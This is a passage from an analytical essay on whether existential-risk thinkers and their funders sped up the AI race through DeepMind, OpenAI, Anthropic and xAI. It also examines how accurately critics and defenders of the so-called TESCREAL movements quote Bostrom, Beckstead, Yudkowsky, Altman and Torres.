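In 2005 Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The next year Thiel, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit at Stanford, according to a passage from Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. Over the next six years the Summit became a prominent meeting place for transhumanists, Extropians and AI researchers, and one of the few places where someone who wanted to build AGI could meet a billionaire who might fund it.

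The journalist Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit. He spoke there, but mainly wanted a minute with Thiel, who had told the previous year's audience that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long. *Book Review*, a post on the Substack Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says that Hassabis's future co-founder Shane Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

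Yudkowsky had less influence on the idea for the company. In 1997 Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the world's best Go player, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain stores and uses knowledge. Mallaby, quoted in a LessWrong *Book Review* of his history, writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Legg was much closer to that crowd. He had worked for Goertzel, the Cosmist, and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century.

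Torres argues in Truthdig that longtermists were partly responsible for DeepMind's founding, and cites an early investment by Tallinn. This is a weak example because Tallinn's fund missed the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he explained in an online exchange, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Thiel's investment is much stronger evidence that the TESCREAL network helped to launch DeepMind, but Thiel wanted new technology to prevent economic decline, which is a different motive from longtermism.

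By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest more in DeepMind, because he thought it too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, after Facebook had offered more. Hodson reports that DeepMind still had plenty of cash, but the LessWrong reviewer, drawing on Mallaby, says money had become a problem. In either case, Google could afford a project that Thiel could not have kept funding alone. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, about 200 times Thiel's initial investment.

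Google's co-founder Larry Page also had his own reasons to want AI. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Torres counts Page as a kind of TESCREAList because of his hopes for digital life. Even if that is fair, Page's interest in AI had a source outside the movement.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

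Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014. After it chose Google, he worried that Page would control AGI and wouldn't care whether humans survived it. At the 2026 trial, Musk said that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist" (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). That explanation is too simple to be the whole story, and it helped his case that OpenAI had abandoned its principles, but his emails from the time confirm that he was frightened. In November 2015 he told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief" (Field, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*).

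Existential-risk researchers probably contributed to this fear. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Altman praised the book on his blog in 2015. A meeting in Puerto Rico that year brought together researchers building AI, including Hassabis and the Google scientist Ilya Sutskever, and people worried about it, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and Musk. The two groups had mostly not talked to each other before, according to the podcast episode *The Scouts*. By the end of the year, Musk had recruited Sutskever to a rival of DeepMind.

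Altman proposed a rival to Google on 25 May 2015, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had decided that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed that he, Musk, Moskovitz, Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar should govern it.

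Altman's argument combines a warning with a plan to compete. Yudkowsky could have accepted the warning, but the plan depended on Altman's belief that nobody could stop the technology. Yudkowsky has since said that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances by destroying a growing spirit of cooperation. Hassabis was angry too. Mallaby reports that Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at its safety meeting at SpaceX before they backed a competitor.

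In a February 2023 post quoted by Religion News Service, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, and had helped DeepMind get money when few people took AGI seriously. Mallaby's history supports the claim about DeepMind, but there is less support for the claim about Yudkowsky's role in OpenAI. Altman may have given him credit partly because he enjoyed thanking one of his fiercest critics. Altman's messages to Musk in May and June 2015 mention Google, safety and regulation but not Yudkowsky, although people don't usually list their intellectual influences in a business proposal.

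### Who paid for OpenAI?

In December 2015, OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges. The founders had been considering $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. Musk gave OpenAI under $45 million while it was a nonprofit, and other donors gave over $90 million, according to a company blog post described in Fortune (2024). The total was roughly $135 million, or about 14% of the amount pledged. Musk exaggerated his contribution in 2023, when he posted that he had donated about $100 million.

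The gap between the $1 billion pledge and the donations that arrived matters for the TESCREAL thesis because the pledge is the largest item in Globaia's list of money given to the bundle. Counting only the donations would reduce the list's total by about $865 million.

Effective altruists also helped fund OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised it $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. That September, according to notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Altman said that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The notes are second-hand, but they suggest that the leading effective altruist donor was trying to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

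Most of OpenAI's first staff came from Google, universities and start-ups, and it had to compete for them. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people.

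OpenAI also needed computers, so commercial firms became involved almost immediately. In April 2016 Musk persuaded Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to let OpenAI buy one of the first units of a new supercomputer. That September Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. Musk testified in 2026 that only he could have got Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to answer the phone, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

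In its account of the dispute, OpenAI writes that by early 2017 it had realised it would need billions of dollars. Sutskever told Musk that July that computing power had become the main limit on progress, and estimated that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Talks about a for-profit company followed, and Musk asked for initial control. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had affected their decisions. This is unusually good evidence of a profit motive because they admitted it privately.

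Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he told Altman that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". When OpenAI first sought private investment that year, it advised investors in its terms to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, about seven times everything OpenAI had raised as a nonprofit. Altman later explained to Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them.

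### Anthropic's early backers and Musk's return

Anthropic is the critics' strongest case. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, saying they wanted to give safety more priority. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022, and his companies provided about $500 million of it. People close to effective altruism therefore supplied most of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds.

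Torres told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". That reasonably described its early backers and some of its founders, but it has become less accurate as ownership has changed. By early 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $3 billion. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold Bankman-Fried's stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Religion News Service also names Karnofsky as an early backer, but Anthropic's announcements of its first two rounds don't list him.

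Anthropic's early funding may have hurried OpenAI too. Anthropic had built a chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back. According to the LessWrong reviewer, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". If both accounts are right, Anthropic, which was founded for safety and funded largely by effective altruists, sped up the race before it had released its chatbot. The rumour probably brought ChatGPT's release forward by weeks or months, since OpenAI already had the technology.

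Musk founded xAI in 2023. He didn't need anyone to introduce him to investors, and in May 2024 xAI raised $6 billion from a group that included Andreessen's firm and a Saudi investment company. He hired researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. He still talked about safety, but he also complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, a motive that isn't part of any of the seven ideologies. At the 2026 trial he argued that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he then had to acknowledge that xAI is a for-profit company.

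| Company | Who had the idea? | Who made the introduction? | Who paid first? | Where did the first staff come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Hassabis and Legg | Yudkowsky, to Thiel | Mostly Thiel | Universities and the games industry |
| OpenAI | Altman and Musk | They already knew each other | Musk, Open Philanthropy and other donors | Google, universities and start-ups |
| Anthropic | The Amodeis and colleagues | Existing friends among effective altruists | Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried | OpenAI |
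| xAI | Musk | Nobody | Musk and venture investors | Other AI companies |

The researchers' role is smaller in the last row. By 2023 a famous founder could raise billions for an AI company without help from people who worried about extinction.

### When safety research made AI more useful

Some safety researchers have sped up AI through their technical work. In 2017, Legg, Dario Amodei, Christiano and three colleagues published a paper about how to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a second program to predict those choices, then trained the robot to do what the program predicted people would prefer. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip.

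OpenAI later applied the method to language. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Christiano and his colleagues wanted AI to follow human intentions, but a model that does so is also much easier to sell. Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI only a little, because companies would have found another way to make their models useful. That is plausible, though ChatGPT depended on the method at its release.

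Amodei's career makes it even harder to separate the groups, because he was a safety researcher who also gave the industry one of its best reasons to spend more. In 2016, while working at Google, he was one of the main contributors to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. He then led research at OpenAI, where he helped create GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020 he and several future co-founders of Anthropic published evidence that language models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. Executives could now estimate the gain from a larger model before paying for it.

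Karnofsky ran grant-making at Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties gave him a clear conflict of interest, even if he never misused his position, because his organisation had funded many of the people who might criticise AI companies.

But Moskovitz's philanthropy also paid for opposition to the race. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to help Russell start a research centre at Berkeley, and $7.7 million to MIRI in 2020. Tallinn likewise owned part of Anthropic while supporting groups that wanted to slow AI down. He told Semafor in 2023 that he was glad to have a company focused on safety but worried that backing one was also a form of proliferation. His worry seems justified, because an investor who hopes to make a race safer still adds a competitor to it.

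Safety staff at AI companies have sometimes changed their employers' decisions. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling a digital currency, and OpenAI abandoned the plan. Musk also opposed it, so the staff were not solely responsible. Safety staff have had much less success persuading companies to stop building larger models.

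Rationalist arguments also gave OpenAI a reason to be less open. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay from Slate Star Codex, a popular rationalist blog, which warned that publishing everything could help a reckless group build dangerous AI. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AGI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". This safety argument also suited a company that would later want to protect its products from competitors.

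### What keeps the race going?

Commercial spending is now far larger than the early donations. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta announced plans to spend about $500 billion between them that year, mainly on data centres and chips. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025, nearly 280 times what OpenAI raised in donations as a nonprofit. Investors valued OpenAI at about $730 billion by April 2026.

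Much of this spending would make sense to a company that didn't believe in AGI. Microsoft rents computing power to other businesses, and Meta uses AI to choose advertisements. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and also sells chips to their competitors, so it profits whichever company wins. Shareholders with no interest in creating posthumans still want Google to keep up with OpenAI. Torres accepts that the profit motive plays a part, and it is now the more obvious explanation for the pace of the race.

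Fear also sustains the race, because lab leaders can always say that someone worse will win if they stop. Musk and his colleagues made this argument about Hassabis for years. In February 2018 Zilis wrote to Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do this and set out to compete with Hassabis through Tesla instead, so the fear of an AI dictator became a reason to hire more engineers when it should have been a reason for caution.

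China came into OpenAI's discussions later than Google did. Altman's original proposal in 2015 didn't mention China. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested that China might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and imagined OpenAI becoming a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. But Brockman and Musk had discussed giving up the nonprofit structure eight days earlier, so concern about China strengthened an argument they were already making for other reasons.

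The LessWrong reviewer goes further and suspects that China is mostly a rationalisation, noting that more hostile countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. That seems right about OpenAI's founding but less so about the present. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have produced strong models, and American officials would worry about them whatever Musk and Altman thought in 2015. DeepMind may have contributed to the rivalry too. Its program AlphaGo beat China's best Go player in May 2017, two months before Beijing published its AI plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", though the government was probably already working on a plan.

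### Would companies have pursued AGI this quickly anyway?

Torres's case is strongest for the early 2010s, when few serious investors would fund an attempt to build AGI. The Singularity Summit gave Hassabis access to one who would. DeepMind's success then alarmed Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, and disagreements within OpenAI led to Anthropic and later xAI. Without DeepMind, the founders of the later companies would have had less to react against. Google also had impressive chatbots before ChatGPT but was slow to release them, so the established companies might have stayed cautious for some time.

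The best case against Torres starts with the technology, none of which required longtermism. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their company the next year, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which GPT and its rivals depend. Also in 2017, Sutskever told Musk that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Once the hardware was cheap enough, somebody would probably have discovered how well large language models worked.

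A rough calculation can help to compare these arguments. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing four to five times a year. Suppose that one company is willing to use *k* times as much as its competitors, and that everyone's use grows fourfold a year. Its lead in years is then

log *k* ÷ log 4.

A company that uses ten times as much gets about 1.7 years ahead, and one that uses 100 times as much gets about 3.3 years ahead. Believers in AGI could therefore have brought powerful models forward by a few years by spending more boldly than everyone else. The calculation assumes that the others would have kept increasing their spending without OpenAI's example. If that assumption is wrong, the believers made a bigger difference.

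Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. He may well be right that several companies would eventually have competed to build very capable AI, since the products are so valuable. But the race could have started later, with fewer companies and less talk of superintelligence. Existential-risk researchers and their funders probably brought it forward by a few years. That effect is substantial, because a few more years would have given governments time to write laws and researchers time to test weaker models. But the effect is much smaller than Torres claims in calling the ideologies the race's root causes.

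### Who is responsible?

Some researchers who feared AI chose to build it. Legg, Dario Amodei and Sutskever all published work on safety and co-founded companies that are trying to create AGI, in Sutskever's case OpenAI. They did more than issue warnings, though they can argue that other people would have taken their places.

Bostrom wrote a book about the dangers of superintelligence, and two of its readers decided to build superintelligence before Google did. Yudkowsky went further by helping DeepMind's founders meet Thiel. He was already warning about AI by then, so the introduction looks like a serious mistake by his own standards, though he could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT. Neither man is responsible for OpenAI in the way that Altman is, because a warning about a technology doesn't oblige anyone to race to build it.

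Donors and their advisers fall somewhere in between. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic knowing what it was building. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money to give away, and years later $500 million of Bankman-Fried's fortune went to Anthropic. That makes MacAskill a distant cause of the company's growth, but nobody could reasonably have expected his career advice to lead to that investment.

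Many existential-risk researchers played no part in causing the AGI race. Tallinn has funded both Anthropic and a group that studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, but that group's work did nothing to hasten AGI.

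## How accurately do TESCREAL critics quote the people they criticise?

TESCREAL critics usually reproduce people's words accurately, but they sometimes leave out an important qualification or claim that a quotation shows more than it does. People who defend the movements have treated the critics' words in much the same way. Six questions help to decide what a quotation is worth:

- Are the words exact?
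- What do the sentences around them add?
- When did the person say it?
- Has the person withdrawn it since?
- Was it a thought experiment, a forecast or a recommendation?
- Does it show what one person thinks, or what a group thinks?

Readers can easily mistake a thought experiment for a recommendation. In Truthdig, Torres ridicules Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better for one person to suffer 50 years of torture than for a vast number of people to each have a barely noticeable eye irritation. Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion, so it is fair evidence of how he reasons. But the argument involves more people than there are atoms in the universe, as Brennan points out, so nobody could act on it.

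Brennan also gives a reason to take such arguments seriously. Studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of theirs, and Brennan concedes that the danger comes from this.

Torres also presents a forecast as a proposal, writing that MacAskill wants us to consider replacing human workers with digital ones to keep the economy growing. In the passage Torres quotes as proof, MacAskill says only that we "might" develop AGI and that it "could replace human workers", including researchers. He clearly sees an advantage in having more researchers, but he doesn't propose replacing human workers in that passage.

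### Altman on the galaxies

Torres wrote in June 2023 that Altman was alluding to longtermism when he said that "galaxies are indeed at risk". Altman did write those words in a social media post about AGI, but in the next clause he questioned why a movement focused on the risk from AGI needed a broader cause. Torres acknowledges only that Altman had questioned the "branding" of longtermism.

Altman may have meant that longtermism was unnecessary, although "branding" makes his complaint sound like a quibble about a name. If AGI might kill everyone now alive, people have an excellent reason to worry about it without any theory about future generations. Torres could reply that someone who cared only about people now alive would hardly have mentioned galaxies, and that seems right too.

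The post is good evidence that Altman thought AGI would affect humanity's future in space, but weak evidence that he accepted longtermism as a moral theory. It is even weaker evidence that longtermism led him to help found OpenAI, which he had done years earlier.

### Beckstead on saving lives in rich and poor countries

Torres published two essays against longtermism in 2021, in Current Affairs and Aeon. The Current Affairs essay quotes three sentences from Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis. According to a long reply, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Torres claimed that these sentences could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy.

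In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) did write that it now seemed to him that saving a life in a rich country was, "other things being equal", "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country". He reasoned that rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving someone there might do more for later generations.

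The surrounding pages narrow the claim considerably. Beckstead says at the start that "important" refers only to good and bad consequences for the world in general. He sets aside justice, special obligations and how much people should sacrifice for future generations. On the page before the quoted passage, he writes that no one knows how far the effects of ordinary good deeds spread into the distant future, or even how positive they are.

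In the passage, Beckstead also supposes that the best ways to improve the far future are broad ones, such as better education. He then considers the opposite possibility, that narrowly targeted projects would do more good. He lists empirical questions that would need answers, such as which existential risks are largest, but says he doesn't examine them at any length. He was therefore giving an example of what his argument might imply, after admitting that nobody had the evidence to establish that conclusion.

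According to the published reply, other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life in a poor country and $500,000 in a rich one. A donor who accepted everything Beckstead wrote should still give to the poor country, unless saving the life in the rich country would do more than 100 times as much good.

That is a strong defence of Beckstead's advice to donors, but costs are sometimes equal. During a pandemic, a dose of a scarce vaccine costs about the same in rich and poor countries, and Beckstead's reasoning would then favour sending it to the richer country unless justice or some other consideration outweighed the benefit. The reply goes too far in saying that the passage has no clear practical consequences. Beckstead put it in a section on why his question is "practically significant", and introduced it as an example of how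 the argument can lead to surprising moral conclusions.

The reply also defends Beckstead's character. He joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it focused only on global poverty, founded its first US group, and gave away thousands of dollars while earning about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, adds that Beckstead had been the organisation's director of research and had worked for a summer at GiveWell, which looks for highly effective charities. He was therefore very unlikely to have been indifferent to poor people, although this doesn't change what the sentence means.

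Torres's quotation supports the serious criticism that a longtermist can end up valuing people partly by how productive they are, which tends to favour those who are already rich. It doesn't support accusing Beckstead of white supremacy, because his argument is about productivity and doesn't mention race. A critic could reasonably object that the policy would still favour mostly white countries over mostly non-white ones, but readers will usually take "white supremacy" to mean a belief that white people are superior, and nothing in the passage expresses that belief.

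Torres also mentioned that Ord had praised the thesis. The thesis is nearly 200 pages long, so Ord's praise for it is no evidence that he agreed with three sentences in it.

### What did Torres leave out of Bostrom's papers?

The reply makes two more complaints, both about Bostrom. The last row of the table shows a similar omission from Torres's 2023 essay in Truthdig.

| What Torres quoted | What Bostrom also wrote |
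|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" | The sentence begins "For standard utilitarians" |
| A catastrophe humanity could recover from is "a small misstep for mankind" | Perhaps we should view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes" |
| Lesser catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" | Such events are tragic for the people immediately affected |

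The first omission is the worst because it presents what one moral theory implies as Bostrom's own advice. According to the reply, Bostrom isn't even a consequentialist (someone who judges actions only by their results). But Torres could have better supported much the same point by quoting a 2013 paper in which Bostrom argued, in his own voice, that reducing existential risk should be a dominant concern whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole.

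The other two omissions make Bostrom seem indifferent to mass death. The critics are right that he considers extinction far worse than a disaster that kills most people but lets civilisation recover. However, someone can think this and still find both horrifying.

The line about the misstep reappeared in Truthdig, again without the sentence that follows it. Torres had also made both halves of the phrase plural inside the quotation marks, which makes a remark about one kind of event sound like a slogan. In the sentence about ripples, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that past disasters, including two world wars, "haven't" greatly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. Torres changed the tense so that the quotation also covers future disasters. Bostrom may well think the same about many future disasters, but a writer who alters a quotation should show the change.

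Another dispute is over the meaning of "existential risk". Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) opens with Tallinn's remark to CNBC in late 2020 that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres calls this perplexing. Tallinn was using the term in the longtermists' narrower sense, in which a disaster can kill millions of people without being an existential risk. He sounds callous if the term is read in its everyday sense, because most people would call a flood that destroyed their country an existential threat to it.

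The reply compares this with calling one crime a genocide and another a murder, which doesn't imply that murder is acceptable. It also says that Torres never argues that climate change would cause extinction or permanent collapse. If so, Torres and Tallinn may agree about what climate change will do. They would still disagree about priorities, since longtermists, as the reply acknowledges, put fewer resources into climate change than into AI or pandemics.

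### Yudkowsky on how many people may die

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should stop large AI training runs everywhere and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. When someone on Twitter asked him how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI", he replied that there should be enough survivors, living close enough together, "to form a viable reproductive population". As long as that was so, he said, humanity might still reach the stars.

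Torres quotes the reply in full and uses it to show that longtermists would accept a nuclear war to protect the distant future. Yudkowsky later deleted the reply because he worried people would think he was calling for a nuclear first strike. He also explained that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons in his Time article. He meant that if a country outside the agreement built a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, other countries should be willing to destroy it, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate.

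This clarification corrects people who say that Yudkowsky wants to start a nuclear war, but not Torres, who had accurately written that he endorsed military strikes "at the risk of" one. The deletion wasn't a retraction, because Yudkowsky was worried about how people would read the reply and didn't say that the answer was wrong.

His defenders have a better argument. If AGI would certainly kill all eight billion of us, then even a terrible war would be the lesser evil for people now alive, and nobody would need longtermism to see it. This works only if the certainty is almost complete. Suppose that the smallest viable population is 10,000. Someone who cared only about the number of people now alive who would die should accept a war that left 10,000 survivors only if the chance *p* that AGI would otherwise kill everyone satisfied

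*p* × 8,000,000,000 > 8,000,000,000 − 10,000,

which means that *p* would have to be above about 99.9999%. At 99%, AGI would kill 7.92 billion people on average, about 80 million fewer than the war.

Yudkowsky is extremely pessimistic, but few people could justify that much confidence in any prediction about technology. Taken literally, his answer therefore makes much more sense if he also cares a great deal about whether there are future generations, and his remark about the stars suggests that he does. Torres's interpretation is sound. But Yudkowsky may not have calculated the value of trillions of future lives, since someone can want humanity to survive without doing so. His answer to a provocative question also doesn't show that other longtermists would accept the same bargain.

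### Bostrom's email and his apology

The quotation that did Bostrom the most damage, "Blacks are more stupid than whites", is exact. It comes from his 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, and the rest of the email does little to excuse it. He gave the sentence as an example of a blunt statement that would offend most people, but he also said that he liked it and thought it was true. He explained that he meant average IQ, denied disliking black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought others would hear the sentence.

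Torres writes in Truthdig that Bostrom apologised for the racial slur but "didn't walk back his claim" about race and intelligence. The first half of this summary wrongly suggests that Bostrom regretted only the slur. In his apology of January 2023, he repudiated the whole email containing it, called the email disgusting, and said that it didn't represent his views "then or now". He also said that he had apologised within a day of sending it.

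The second half is fairer. Bostrom never said in his apology that the email's central claim was false, although if the email didn't represent his views, that claim presumably didn't either. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in ability, and left it to people with more expertise to debate whether genes also played a part. This doesn't make clear what he believes about race and intelligence, and Torres reasonably found that inadequate. It would have been more accurate to say that he disowned the email but avoided saying whether its central claim was true.

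In August 2023, two months after Torres's essay, Bostrom reported that an Oxford University investigation had accepted his apology as sincere and concluded that he wasn't a racist. That is some evidence about his character, but it doesn't make the apology any clearer.

Torres's interpretation of another remark is less well supported. Bostrom said "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" was distracting him from important work, and Torres calls this a clear reference to social justice activists. The timing makes that plausible, but Bostrom doesn't identify anyone in the words Torres quotes. He might equally have meant journalists, or everyone who had written to him that week.

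The email is evidence that Bostrom held a racist view in 1996, and his apology leaves it unclear how much of that view he still held in 2023. Neither is much evidence of what people who later read his work on AI believe.

### Do the defenders quote Torres fairly?

Brennan's essay contains a mistake much like those in Torres's essays. Brennan quotes a passage from Aeon in which Torres warns that new technology will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe if it continues to develop at the current rate. Brennan then asks "The solution?" and answers with Torres's words about the need "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation".

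In Aeon, the words about halting innovation come before the warning, and Torres qualifies them with an "if" and a "perhaps". Brennan leaves out both qualifications and reverses the order, which makes a tentative suggestion look like the conclusion of an argument. Brennan concedes that Torres may be phrasing these beliefs "more strongly than they hold them", but some of that strength comes from Brennan's editing.

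After this brief hedge, Brennan supposes that Torres means every word, and describes the consequences: no new clean stoves, no better solar panels, and perhaps no ventilators for premature babies. By the end of the essay, Brennan accuses Torres of "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres contradicts this in the Aeon passage, saying that people will need advanced technology to escape the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

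Brennan does have other evidence that Torres's views are radical. In another article, Torres called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature, and Brennan can fairly ask how hospitals would manage in such a world. But Brennan is holding Torres to the most extreme implications of these ideas, which is what Brennan complains Torres does to others. A person who wants much less growth may still want ventilators, just as a longtermist who wants to prevent extinction may still want to cure malaria.

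The reply to the 2021 essays has smaller faults of the same kind. It accuses Torres of selective quotation, but misquotes Beckstead's qualification as "all else being equal", which doesn't change the meaning. More seriously, it improves Beckstead's argument by adding that people in rich countries might be better placed to prevent future catastrophes. In the passage at issue, Beckstead mentions only innovation and productivity, which are less appealing reasons for saving one person before another.

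Both sides have therefore left out qualifications that would have made an opponent sound more reasonable, and they have been slow to correct the omissions. Torres narrowed the TESCREAL label after complaints that it covered too many people, but still quoted the line about the misstep in 2023 without the sentence that softens it.

### What can a few quotations show about a movement?

Even perfectly accurate quotations can give a false picture of a group, because the critic has chosen them for being shocking. Imagine a movement with 1,000 writers, each of whom has published 500 passages about ethics or technology. If only one passage in 10,000 is appalling, a patient critic can still find

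1,000 × 500 ÷ 10,000 = 50

appalling passages, which is plenty for a book. The same critic could find 50 in a movement where nearly everyone thought that way. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how many passages the critic read and rejected, and critics seldom say.

Famous people are also a poor sample of their own movement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky became well known partly by defending startling conclusions. Both have been writing in public since the 1990s, so critics have much more of their writing to search through than they would for a laboratory scientist who joined an effective altruist group in 2020.

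Torres responds in Truthdig that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but "the most radical views are often championed by the most influential figures". This is a good reply when the claim is about power. If Musk controls an AI company, his beliefs matter, and a survey of his engineers wouldn't establish what they are. But when Gebru and Torres say that discriminatory attitudes are pervasive in a community, they need evidence about its ordinary members.

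They could also ask whether the famous people's followers share the view in the quotation, since people influenced by someone on one subject don't necessarily share that person's other opinions. Thousands of people have read Bostrom's book on superintelligence without seeing his emails, and many of those who later read the emails were appalled.

Defenders also often rely on unrepresentative samples, such as the people they know. One effective altruist in Washington, DC, replied to Brennan's essay that the label didn't match how the people they knew thought and behaved, and concluded that Torres's criticisms were mostly straw men or in bad faith. But they admitted to having little contact with AI safety researchers or with effective altruists in San Francisco.

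A fairer method would be to choose the people or texts before knowing what they contain, as Pérez-Urbina partly did in his study of AI executives' essays. Researchers could pick 100 effective altruists at random and ask each of them whether a life in a rich country is more important to save than one in a poor country. If 3% or more of the whole movement agreed, the chance that nobody in the sample would say so is at most

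0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 5%.

If nobody agreed, and people answered honestly, we could be fairly confident that the view was rare. If 40 agreed, Torres would have much better evidence than three sentences from a thesis. The researchers should also ask people outside the movement the same question, since some of them might agree too.
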